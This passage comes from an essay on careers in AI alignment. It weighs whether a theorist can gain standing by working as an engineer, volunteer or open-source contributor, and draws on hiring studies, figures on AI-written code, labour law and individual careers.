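Judging by the advertisements, the most an engineer can usually expect is to own a project within someone else's agenda. The small number of places higher up could explain this without any prejudice against engineers. A team of twenty, for example, might run hundreds of tests in a year but only eight projects, under two agendas. Anthropic chooses to work as one cohesive team on "just a few large-scale research efforts", according to its advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, and looks for people who prefer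 collaborative projects to "extensive solo efforts". An engineer could presumably join its frequent research discussions, but putting more people on each question means that a smaller share of them can have chosen it.

### Infrastructure and implementation

An infrastructure engineer maintains the systems that many projects share, such as the software that divides up a computing cluster or the tools that display results. Google DeepMind's safety team has a small group for this. If an infrastructure engineer had handled the crashed conversations, they would have fixed the fault and moved on to another team's problem. They would have had no reason to read the transcripts and so would not have noticed the long prompt.

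Infrastructure work influences research indirectly. If a new tool cuts an experiment from a month to an afternoon, people will run that experiment far more often, so the engineer who decides which tool to build first has some influence over what the team learns. FAR.AI says its infrastructure work is meant to let the institute "ask bigger questions". But other people still choose those questions, and colleagues come to know the engineer as the person who keeps the systems running.

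Engineers in implementation roles, which turn safety research into parts of a company's products, also have little say in what to research, in their case because the product determines the question. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* describes a job meant to make model launches less risky. The engineer is accountable for the safety and behaviour of the newest Gemini models in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The job includes research, but the launch determines its topic and deadline. Shah noted in 2025 that people on the frontier safety side of his team, which develops and carries out Google's policy on dangerous capabilities, were somewhat more likely than the rest to have tasks assigned to them. This doesn't make the work less valuable, since a defence that works on launch day may prevent more harm than most papers do.

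Someone who joins now is more likely to end up in this kind of work than someone who joined in 2021. Farquhar and Shah expect their team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice, and MATS has found separate research and implementation tracks in the field's hiring. A job's title is a poor guide to its track. The mitigations job is titled "Research Engineer", but so is Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, in which everyone contributes to both research and engineering. A third job with that title, which Google advertised in July 2026, combines inventing alignment methods, building control systems for production and working with product teams, so an applicant would have to ask how much time goes to each.

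### Engineers who became leads

Tom Brown is the most impressive case. The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists him as a co-founder of Anthropic and a former member of technical staff at OpenAI and at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. He was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and so one of the two engineers in Jones's anecdote. His career shows that an engineer can lead a project that changes the field. It shows less about promotion, because he reached the top of Anthropic by helping to found it.

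Catherine Olsson began a doctorate on computational models of human vision but left to work on AI safety, and worked at OpenAI and Google Brain before Anthropic. She is listed first on Anthropic's 2022 paper about induction heads, the parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has already seen. Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning doctorate at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview and got the job. He became the first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on training language models from people's preferences. It is encouraging that both led important papers without finishing a doctorate, although both had some research training from starting one.

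*So you want to work on technical AI safety* is a first-person account by a research lead at Timaeus, a small alignment research organisation. The lead describes taking a doctorate in combinatorics, working for a couple of years as a software engineer at startups, completing a fellowship and then finding the Timaeus job through LessWrong. The engineering came before the move into alignment, so it was not the lead's way into an organisation's discussions. The lead later learned that one of their blog posts had been fairly influential in the decision to hire them. They also note that a "researcher" at a smaller organisation does some mixture of engineering and science, which makes it hard to tell when someone moves from one to the other.

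Buck Shlegeris, who helped to build Redwood, did not rise through its ranks, though he sometimes comes up as another example. *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, one of its early recruitment posts, already lists him as chief technology officer and one of three people in charge.

Brown, Olsson and Ziegler come closest to what Mayer's adviser had in mind, since they took technical jobs at existing organisations and went on to lead important work there. Nothing in these histories suggests that any of them arrived with a private agenda and persuaded an employer to adopt it. (Other careers began with unpaid work on open-source software, which is a different route.)

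Engineers who wanted to lead and never did are much harder to find, because they have little reason to publish an account of years spent running other people's experiments. This produces survivorship bias, the error of judging a plan only by the people for whom it worked. If five engineers have become leads, the plan works half the time if ten tried but one time in a hundred if five hundred did, and readers can't tell which from the five success stories.

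Working out how often engineers become leads would require a list of everyone alignment organisations hired as engineers in a given year, what each of them had hoped to do, and what they were doing five years later. No organisation has published such a list. Their hopes matter because many engineers like engineering and would turn down a lead's job, so a low rate would not prove that anyone had held them back.

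A candidate can't tell from vacancies how often engineers go on to lead research. Anthropic's research vacancies in April 2026 included more than 25 with "Research Engineer" in the title and one with "Research Lead". That could mean that leads are rare, or that Anthropic promotes its own engineers and doesn't often need to advertise. A candidate can get a better figure for one team by asking in an interview how many of the engineers who joined three years ago have since started their own projects.

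Another reason for caution is that these careers began early. When an organisation is about to grow from twenty people to two hundred, almost any competent person already there may end up leading something. An engineer who joins a team of two hundred competes with many more colleagues for each opening, and the organisation has probably settled its main agendas.

### Boyle's assistants

In *The Invisible Technician*, the sociologist Steven Shapin (1989) described Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century laboratory, where the people who did the experiments had no voice in the claims. Boyle directed and dictated while assistants built the apparatus, prepared the chemicals and performed the experiments, according to *The invisible drones*, a Science Musings column (1990) that summarised Shapin's article. Scientists of the time insisted that truth came only from hands-on contact with nature, but according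 to the column they tended to hire other people to do that work, and kept them out of sight to protect their own standing as gentlemen.

Shapin traced this to social class. Gentlemen did the thinking, assistants supplied the skill and labour, and only the thinking counted towards authorship. He suggested, a little mischievously, that when masters mentioned their technicians, they were usually explaining a mistake or an accident.

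Denis Papin, one of Boyle's assistants, died in obscurity, although John Lienhard of the University of Houston credits him with starting the development of the steam engine. Lienhard concludes that people who work through assistants can solve problems but cannot create new science. Boyle's laboratory is evidence against that, since it produced the law relating the pressure of a gas to its volume. Robert Hooke, another assistant, built Boyle's air pump and became one of the most famous scientists in England. His career is a poor guide to the prospects of Boyle's assistants, just as Brown's is a poor guide to those of engineers at OpenAI.

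Much of the comparison doesn't apply to engineers in alignment. Nobody in the field needs to be a gentleman, and engineers' names appear on papers, often first. OpenAI pays its alignment researchers and engineers a base salary of $295,000 to $500,000, and an engineer whose colleagues ignore them can move to a competitor.

Shapin thought the old arrangements were "not wholly irrelevant" to modern science, and the division between thinking and making survives in places. The AI Security Institute's separate requirements for scientists and engineers are a mild version of it. The comparison fits infrastructure engineers best. Like the people who built Boyle's pumps, they make equipment that every result depends on, and they are often absent when their colleagues discuss what the results mean.

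## How hard is it to be hired as an engineer now that AI writes much of the code?

Mayer's adviser assumed that an alignment organisation would take him on, at least if he worked unpaid. That was optimistic even in May 2024, because few organisations had anyone free to supervise a newcomer. They are still short of supervisors, and AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies, including much of what a newcomer would once have written.

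### The shortage of supervisors

John Teichman looked into the shortage for MATS Research. In the last three months of 2025 he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. The findings indicate what employers think, but not how common each view is.

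The interviewees said the field has plenty of able juniors but too few senior researchers to mentor them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse, and more money doesn't change that. An organisation that can't train anybody has to hire people who need hardly any supervision, usually experienced researchers who could set their own agenda.

A bad hire also does more harm when supervision is scarce. Suppose a research lead has time to supervise four juniors, and a new hire turns out to need as much help as two. Until that person improves or leaves, the lead can supervise only two others. A cautious lead would therefore rather leave the position unfilled than hire someone they don't know.

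A CV and a day of interviews reveal little about how much help a candidate will need in their third month, but someone who has worked with them will know. MATS found that employers therefore rely mainly on having worked with the candidate themselves, or on a calibrated reference, meaning a judgement from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose past judgements the employer trusts. Both count for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Praise is much more informative when it comes from a mentor who has called three people out of thirty outstanding and was right about all three.

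This creates a circular problem for the unaffiliated researcher. Mayer was supposed to take the job so that colleagues could see him work and vouch for him, but he needed someone to vouch for him to get the job. His admirer's recommendation would have helped little. His teammates at AI Safety Camp had seen him work for months, but a hiring manager would probably not have heard of them either.

The job is also less valuable to the people who can get it. Anyone with a strong reference from a well-known alignment researcher already has much of the credibility the job would bring, and could show the same reference to a funder.

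Newcomers usually prove themselves through a fellowship, where a mentor watches them work for some months. MATS concluded that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. It runs one, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the rest of what the interviewees told Teichman supports it. Even so, some employers thought three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted a four-week trial purely for assessment, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Such a trial would suit someone like Mayer, who might do better in a month of work than on paper, provided that an organisation short of supervisors could find someone to watch him.

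Some of the larger organisations had people who could supervise, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring, and a candidate's references can't change that.

Implementation roles are especially hard to enter from outside. MATS found that the big AI companies fill them largely with engineers they already employ. A safety measure in a product has to cut harmful answers without making the model refuse harmless requests or get worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can study this trade-off outside such a company, and managing it takes senior software skills that people usually build up over years in industry. Outsiders have a better chance at the research roles, if they know a lot about something specific, such as testing language models, or are strongly committed to the company's safety mission.

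So the safety job most like ordinary software engineering is one of the hardest for an outside programmer to get. An engineer who already works elsewhere in the company has a much better chance. An unaffiliated researcher could take any engineering job at an AI company and try to transfer later, but this would add a stage, and perhaps a couple of years, to an already long plan.

### Whom employers wanted in 2024

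MATS had asked similar questions around the time of Mayer's appeal. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting half an hour to two hours. They sorted people in the field into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing agenda, and use each result to decide what to try next. Connectors create new agendas by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing projects and people.

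Safety teams at the big companies wanted Iterators most, because they had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators most. Those with ten to thirty staff were keener on Amplifiers, since someone had to manage the Iterators they had already hired. Several interviewees told MATS they wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

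Mayer is almost purely a Connector. Small organisations had little use for a second Connector, because most had formed around the ideas of their founder, who was one. One interviewee, asked about hiring a "big ideas" person, complained of "'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas, but Mayer had no such record. Funders of independent research had a similar view, and preferred proposals on a few promising existing directions to many new agendas. Yams and colleagues also thought there were few openings for theoretical work that wasn't tied to current AI systems.

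To that extent Mayer's adviser was right. In 2024 employers wanted people who could build and run experiments far more than they wanted theorists, so a theorist who could program was better off applying as a programmer. But almost every role at the big companies required excellent software skills, and yams and colleagues warned that many developers risk being overwhelmed by a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Even a good Iterator from another field might need six months or more of extra training.

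A reader of the 2024 study objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection is sound as a point about what the field needs, since a new agenda may be most valuable in an organisation that doesn't exist yet. But it doesn't help someone looking for a job at an existing organisation.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that research engineers mattered more than the study implied, and that one of the team's recent papers would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. They added that managers were the team's most important hire, because a shortage of them was likely to limit its growth. One of the study's authors answered that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, and that research engineering is largely an Iterator's job. So in 2024, too, hiring more engineers depended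 on hiring managers first, even at a team that badly wanted engineers.

### How many jobs, and how many applicants

The 80,000 Hours job board gives some idea of the number of openings. Between March 2023 and March 2026 it carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations. Each posting is tagged with the main skills the employer wants, and can have several tags. Research was the most common tag, on 43% of postings. Software engineering was on 20.7%, a little behind policy.

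| Employer | Postings | Research | Research and software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 43% | 9.9% |
| AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54.4% | 20.9% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 46.6% | 9.8% |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 10% |

The last column most closely matches the job Mayer's adviser had in mind. It comes to 362 postings in three years, or about ten a month across the whole field. Nearly half of the postings that asked for software engineering also asked for research skills.

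The AI companies in the table are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. They asked for information security most often, on 48.7% of their postings. They advertised slightly more jobs combining software with security (129) than with research (111). Protecting models from theft is valuable work, but it wouldn't bring a theorist much closer to research discussions.

These figures are rough because some employers fill posts without advertising, a single posting can cover several vacancies, and some vacancies appear more than once. The figures also combine all three years, which hides any change in demand for engineers.

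Figures for applicants per engineering post are scarce. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and others report hundreds for one role. Reading 670 applications at five minutes each would take 56 hours, and some reviewers spend only 30 seconds on each. One hiring manager routinely finds at least 20 people in a round who look ready for the next stage. If engineering posts are similar, a fully qualified candidate may have only a one in twenty chance of being hired.

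AI has made written applications less informative too. Recruiters now see CVs that match the advertisement too exactly to be genuine, and some applicants can't talk about their listed experience on a call. Employers who no longer trust written applications have one more reason to ask colleagues for recommendations.

Google DeepMind tries to get round this by asking applicants to its safety team for a paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job, in "simple blunt language", and promises that a real person will read them. A short screening interview follows, and practising for it makes little difference. A fairly small number of candidates go on to about four longer interviews, and a very small number to a last round with particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. This would have been a better test than most for Mayer, because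 he could explain at length why he cared about the problem. It would also have taken little of his time compared with the years he might spend in the job.

### How much of the code AI writes

In 2021, Jones argued that the field needed engineers because safety experiments required far more software than its researchers could build. AI agents, models that can write, run and correct code with little help, now build much of that software.

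Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found from OpenAI's usage records that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much text and code with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. Nolan's *AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said in January that he had not written any code himself for more than two months.

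None of this shows how many engineers a team needs. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how much faster engineers work when AI writes a given share of the code. If an engineer spends one day a week typing code and four days deciding what to build and debugging it, an AI that does all the typing saves at most one day. An agent that also does the debugging saves much more.

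Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines are not always better. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a doubling of output would matter to a team lead deciding whether to hire a fifth engineer.

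The effects in ordinary companies have been much smaller. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all, using records from 718 firms up to March 2026. Agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, but the firms did not complete measurably more work, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The extra code created a backlog in review. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revising. The number of engineers did not fall measurably either, although the data could not exclude a drop of up to 13.8%.

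Anthropic has run into the same problem and calls code review a new bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

AI coding agents make the shortage of supervisors worse for newcomers. A junior engineer used to take up some of a senior colleague's time but produce code in return. Agents now produce code sooner and without a salary, and their work takes up the same colleague's time. Junior engineers therefore compete with agents for the attention of the few people who can tell good work from bad.

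Juniors also get less out of the tools. Teichman's interviewees told him that experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and send it back, while juniors often accept it. Somebody then has to rewrite the messy code. An employer who has seen this may decide that an agent alone causes fewer problems than a junior using one.

### The fall in junior hiring

Anthropic's hiring has shifted towards experienced people. Juniors made up 27% of its new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Advertisements for junior posts have dropped especially fast since December 2025.

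The number of juniors has fallen less than their share. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and still has more technical posts than before. If its technical hiring also tripled, it hires as many juniors now, at 9% of the total, as it did at 27%. If its technical staff tripled too, the 14% who are now junior are twice as many people as before. A beginner's chances may still have fallen, because many more beginners presumably apply to such a well-known company.

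In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese-language account of the same research. By then the engineering and research teams were systematically giving junior posts a lower priority. Routine coding and bug-fixing had increasingly gone to Claude, and the change was sharpest for performance engineers, who make programs run faster.

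*Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian article, reports that some outside researchers have questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's research. Anthropic sells the agents in question and, according to the Guardian, might list on the stock market as soon as November. Growth could also explain part of the change, because a company that triples in a year needs experienced people to run its new teams, whatever its software can do.

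BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* reposts a recruiter's count of LinkedIn profiles, in which 1,680 engineers had a median of 12.2 years' experience before joining Anthropic. Only 50 of them, or 3%, had less than three years. The count is rough, since it lists 15 engineers as joining before 2021, the year Anthropic started work. Its 3% is also far below the company's own figure of 14% for junior staff, so the two must define a beginner differently. Still, Mayer's three years of making video games would put him close to the bottom on either definition.

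All of these figures cover Anthropic's engineers in general. Its safety teams may hire differently, and a nonprofit with fifteen staff almost certainly does.

### A closing route, or a higher bar

This evidence could mean that the engineering route is closing. Employers in the 2025 MATS study still wanted Iterators, but they expected to need fewer people in junior technical jobs within two to five years, as AI takes over running experiments. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, someone who trains as an engineer now to enter the field will arrive just as demand moves back towards the kind of work Mayer was already doing.

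An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how much alignment research AI can now do. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, and an alignment team would have given nearly all the work between those two stages to its Iterators.

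Automation may also weaken the second claim in the adviser's plan, that good engineering earns credibility. The engineer who won the lead's trust spotted the overlong prompt while reading transcripts of crashed conversations. Today an agent would probably fix the crashes, and the engineer might never open the transcripts. In Anthropic's collection of staff comments, one employee regretted a similar loss. Colleagues used to ask each other for help with a script, and each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", but now they ask Claude. A newcomer therefore has fewer chances to become known by being helpful.

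The other reading is that good engineers are worth more than ever, because each of them can direct much more work. On this view, employers have raised their standards but are still hiring. Google DeepMind's safety team still has roles that depend more on engineering skill than on research experience. It lets candidates use coding agents in every engineering interview, cares mostly about how productive they will be with them, and expects most people who refuse to use them to fail. Anthropic tells applicants that about half of its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning. FAR.AI's advertisement for a *Senior Research Engineer* invites software engineers who want to move into safety research, though it asks for experienced ones.

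These employers now look for different things in an engineer. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation skill. When a reader asked how MATS's 2024 findings had held up, a MATS staff member replied that nobody had formally checked, but that companies now seemed to want a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least an Iterator with "extreme research taste". That describes an unaffiliated researcher who has good ideas and can also get an experiment running quickly, not one who has only a theory. A theorist should be careful about relying on the predicted demand for Connectors, because the employers who predicted it had mostly been hiring Iterators, and those MATS interviewed in 2024 had disagreed about what they would need next.

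Both readings can be right, because they fit different people. An engineer with ten years' experience who can direct agents and spot a bad result probably has a better chance of being hired than before, at least at organisations that will consider someone without a reference. The chances are worse for the kind of person Mayer's adviser was talking about, a good programmer with two or three years' experience and nobody to recommend them.

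For experienced engineers, it would help to know how many engineers safety teams hire each year and how many experiments they run. If the number of experiments grows while hiring stops, agents are replacing engineers at every level. If both grow, the engineers are directing the agents. It would also help to know how many of the new hires came from outside the field without a reference from inside it, since a team that valued judgement above connections would sometimes hire such people.

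Another test is whether judgement stays scarce. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had led a Claude session down a wrong path, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate model that could see how each session ended compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 had it 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If that 20% rises towards 50%, the research taste of both engineers and research leads will be worth much less to employers.

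Agents might also reduce the time a lead spends supervising newcomers, who could ask an agent why the cluster rejected a job or have it check a draft analysis before the lead sees it. If a lead could supervise eight people instead of four, organisations could take more chances on unknown applicants, and the shortage that MATS described would ease. So far employers report the opposite, with senior staff spending the time they save on reading what the agents wrote.

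## Can a researcher volunteer as an engineer instead?

Mayer's adviser suggested working for free. An organisation with no salary to offer might still accept a volunteer engineer, but a commenter on *Fund me please* replied that somebody has to coordinate an unpaid worker and check what they produce.

### What a volunteer costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a volunteer gives ten hours a week and needs three hours of a senior researcher's time. The organisation loses if the senior researcher works more than 3.3 times as fast as the volunteer, because they would have done more in those three hours than the volunteer does in ten. Someone who already knows the code and can hand the routine parts to an AI agent could easily be that much faster.

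Three hours is realistic. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who mentor together at MATS, each meet every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, according to their advertisement *Apply for alignment mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*. MATS also lists mentors at the nonprofit Transluce who offer more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. Reading the fellow's code takes additional time. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that many researchers supervise people "very grudgingly", though he enjoys it.

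A volunteer should need less help over time. Suppose a volunteer works ten hours a week and needs three hours of a senior researcher's time each week for the first eight weeks, then one hour a week. If a senior hour is worth five volunteer hours, then by the end of week eight the volunteer has worked 80 hours and used 24 senior hours, which are worth 120, so the organisation is 40 hours behind. After that it gains five hours a week and breaks even in week 16. If the volunteer finds paid work and leaves after three months, the organisation would have done better to refuse the offer.

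Volunteers do tend to stop contributing. EleutherAI, now a nonprofit research institute, began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, and it relied on volunteers for its first few years. Some of its members, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), report in *EleutherAI* that people who began a project enthusiastically sometimes lost interest, delivered their work late or never delivered it. Phang and colleagues considered this a real threat to the group's future, even though EleutherAI had unusually motivated members and famous projects to attract them.

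### What the law allows

Even if an organisation has time to supervise a volunteer, the law may require it to pay them. The rules differ between companies and charities, and between the United States and the United Kingdom.

| | Company | Nonprofit or charity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Must pay employees. Can leave an intern unpaid only if the intern is the main beneficiary | Can accept volunteers who expect no pay, usually part-time and not in place of regular staff |
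| United Kingdom | Must pay anyone who legally counts as a worker, apart from students on course placements and a few other exceptions | Can accept volunteers, and can also give an unpaid "voluntary worker" fixed duties while covering only expenses |

American companies can rarely use volunteers. *Fair Labor Standards Act*, by the law firm Ward and Smith, quotes the Department of Labor as stating that employees "may not volunteer services to for-profit private sector employers". Internships are the exception. The department's *Fact Sheet #71* (2018) lists seven factors that courts weigh when deciding whether an intern must be paid, none of them decisive. They include whether the training resembles a course, whether the internship ends once the intern stops learning, and whether the intern's work complements paid staff's work instead of displacing it. A self-taught programmer who spent a year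 repairing a company's training code would do badly on all three.

American nonprofits have more freedom, but the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14A* (2015) describes typical volunteers as part-timers who don't do work that regular employees would otherwise do. This is awkward for Mayer's adviser, because colleagues learn more about a volunteer whose work closely resembles an engineer's job, but that resemblance also weakens the legal case for not paying.

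In Britain, someone is a volunteer if they get no reward and can stay at home without penalty, even if a manager supervises them when they come in. The government's guidance, *Minimum wage*, says that a person may volunteer to gain experience or in the hope of a good reference, but it treats a promise of paid work as a reward. In one of its examples, a record company offers Amanda three months on expenses only, followed by a salaried post, and so owes her the minimum wage for all three months. A researcher can therefore volunteer in the hope of an engineering job, but an organisation that promises one may have to pay them from the first day.

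The government asked for views on unpaid work in 2025. In the UK government's *Government response to Making Work Pay*, it kept the exemption for charities and promised tougher action against illegal unpaid internships. (Mayer lives in Germany, so he would have to check German law as well.)

### Contributing to public code

Few alignment organisations have volunteers on their research teams. Even EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and only a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. But much of the software that alignment researchers use is open source, so any programmer can start reading it, using it and proposing changes right away, without asking permission.

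TransformerLens, for example, is a library that researchers use to examine what happens inside a language model as it processes text. Suppose a user reports that it gives wrong numbers for a recently released model. A contributor writes a short test that exposes the fault, then fixes the fault and submits the test and the fix as a pull request, the standard way to propose a change. Automated tests then check whether the fix breaks anything else. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the library, reads the code and may ask for a simpler version. The contributor rewrites it, and the maintainer accepts it.

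The maintainer has now seen how the contributor writes code and takes criticism. After ten such exchanges, the maintainer can give an employer a calibrated reference, the kind hiring managers value most. The exchanges are also public, so an employer who has never heard of the maintainer can read them and run the code.

Reviewing pull requests takes time too, but that time is easier to control than the time a volunteer in the office takes up. The contributor finds the task and finishes a first version before anyone else has to look at it. A busy maintainer can leave the pull request for a fortnight, and can reject bad work without dismissing anyone.

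A research lead can learn more about a volunteer from a new evaluation than from a bug fix. Coding agents can write a tidy fix in minutes, so a single accepted pull request is weaker evidence of skill than it was a few years ago. Bug fixes also show little research taste, because the bug determines the task. The AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, and anyone can write a test for it. To test whether a model behaves worse when nobody is watching, the volunteer has to decide what counts as bad behaviour and make sure that prompt length doesn't explain the result. A research lead can learn something about the volunteer's judgement from those choices.

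Some mentors accept this kind of evidence. One project in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, a five-week online programme, asks applicants to show open-source contributions, skill in designing experiments or strong software testing. Participants then package their own experiments as a reusable Inspect task.

### People who came in through public code

Joseph Bloom's career comes closest to the one Mayer's adviser had in mind. He studied computational biology and statistics, and once described himself as living on a grant and focusing on learning about AI. He did independent research on the inner workings of decision transformers, models that choose actions by predicting sequences, and became one of two maintainers of TransformerLens. He also wrote SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier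 to interpret. He now leads the AI Security Institute's work on model transparency, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, so he chooses research as well as doing it.

It is hard to tell how much of this he owes to the code. Bloom also completed a MATS fellowship under Nanda and co-founded Decode Research, an organisation that builds tools for safety researchers. Either could also have impressed an employer, though the code may have helped him get the fellowship and start Decode.

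Hailey Schoelkopf's route was quicker. According to *Hailey Schoelkopf Resume* (Schoelkopf, 2024), she began contributing to BigScience, an open research collaboration, as an independent researcher in March 2022. By September, while still an undergraduate at Yale, she was a research scientist at EleutherAI. She later co-led maintenance of its evaluation harness, a widely used tool for testing language models, and the creation of Pythia, a set of models built for studying how training works. EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit only in early 2023, so the post may have been unpaid at first.

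Leo Gao and Sid Black are less useful as examples, because they founded EleutherAI with Connor Leahy, and a newcomer today can't do that. Gao was the first author of both the evaluation harness and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models. Black led work on several of the group's models, then left with Leahy to start Conjecture, which EleutherAI described as a new alignment research organisation. Black later published research with Bloom as part of the AI Security Institute's transparency team. Their careers do show that volunteers can build things that the whole field uses.

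All four also had careers that went well, and the MATS website doesn't have biographies of contributors who repaired TransformerLens for a year and never heard from an employer.

Newcomers could also join EleutherAI's research discussions without doing any engineering first. In 2022 its members held nearly all their discussions in public. Anyone with a research question could run a first experiment, recruit volunteers and ask for a share of the group's computing power. Phang and colleagues had seen people with little background in computer science become core contributors or even lead projects within weeks. At the time this would have suited Mayer better than a job, because he could have looked for a collaborator among people already following the discussions.

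EleutherAI has since become harder to join casually, and now asks people who mainly want to learn about AI research to observe. Its summer programme offers them a more structured way in. More than 500 people applied to the first one in 2025, and EleutherAI accepted 142, of whom 99 were still active at the end. One participant, a physicist, went on to a theory-heavy stream at MATS. He thought the programme had made him look like an aspiring researcher with a lot of mathematics rather than a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". EleutherAI chose which testimonials to publish, but this one is encouraging for a theorist, because a few weeks of practical work seem to have helped him be taken seriously for more theoretical research.

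Open collaboration is a poor fit for some research agendas. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can take an idea from a public discussion and publish it first, and that the group can't check every conversation for dangerous information. Mayer could repair a library without revealing anything about his theory, but he couldn't develop the theory there if he wanted to keep it secret.

### Who can afford it

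Ten hours a week for six months comes to 260 hours, or six and a half full-time weeks without pay. Somebody with savings or a grant can manage that, and Bloom had a grant while he was learning. A person with rent to pay and a family to support has to take those hours from evenings or paid work.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes how Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, redesigned an events page for one organisation and rebuilt another's whole website, both unpaid, while treating her paid work as a side project. After six months she had promising leads but no confirmed contract. She had also heard "whispers of exploitation" from other newcomers. She thought the combination of people wanting to help, having to work for free to get paid work, and being expected to make sacrifices for the cause let organisations take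 advantage of them, though she didn't object to any of these on its own.

One commenter on her post, Karen Maria Alston, wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her own mentors was leaving because she needed an income. Another doubted that the field was short of people like Marais, since employers who badly needed them presumably wouldn't leave them to work unpaid for months.

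Marais and the people who replied to her mostly do design, communications and operations, so we can't tell from their experience how often organisations expect engineers to work for free. But organisations have the same incentive wherever more people want to enter a field than there are jobs, and by all accounts this is true of alignment engineering.

Organisations could pay for a trial instead. Mark Aiken, commenting on Marais's post, proposed short contracts for defined pieces of work, so that the organisation gets something useful and both sides find out whether they suit each other. A trial also makes better use of supervision. Suppose a candidate works full-time for four weeks and needs six senior hours a week, twice as many as the volunteer. If each senior hour is again counted as five of the candidate's, the 24 hours of supervision are equivalent to 120 hours, and the organisation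 gets 160 in return. It comes out ahead within a month, compared with nearly four months for the volunteer.

A day is too short to judge a research engineer, but people in the British consultation who had done work trials most often said they lasted a day or less, and 28 of 32 received no pay or expected none. An unpaid trial lasting a month is the kind the government wants to stop. It agreed with employers' representatives that trials should not run for extended periods in which the employer gains substantial value from the work.

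A bounty is a fixed payment for a specified result, such as repairing a listed fault or reproducing a published experiment. It needs even less supervision than a trial, because the organisation only has to check the result. But the worker risks going unpaid if someone else solves the same problem. Bounties also work best for tasks that someone can describe exactly and test automatically, which rules out work like Mayer's theory of intelligence. Those are also the tasks that coding agents do best.

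### When the tool takes over

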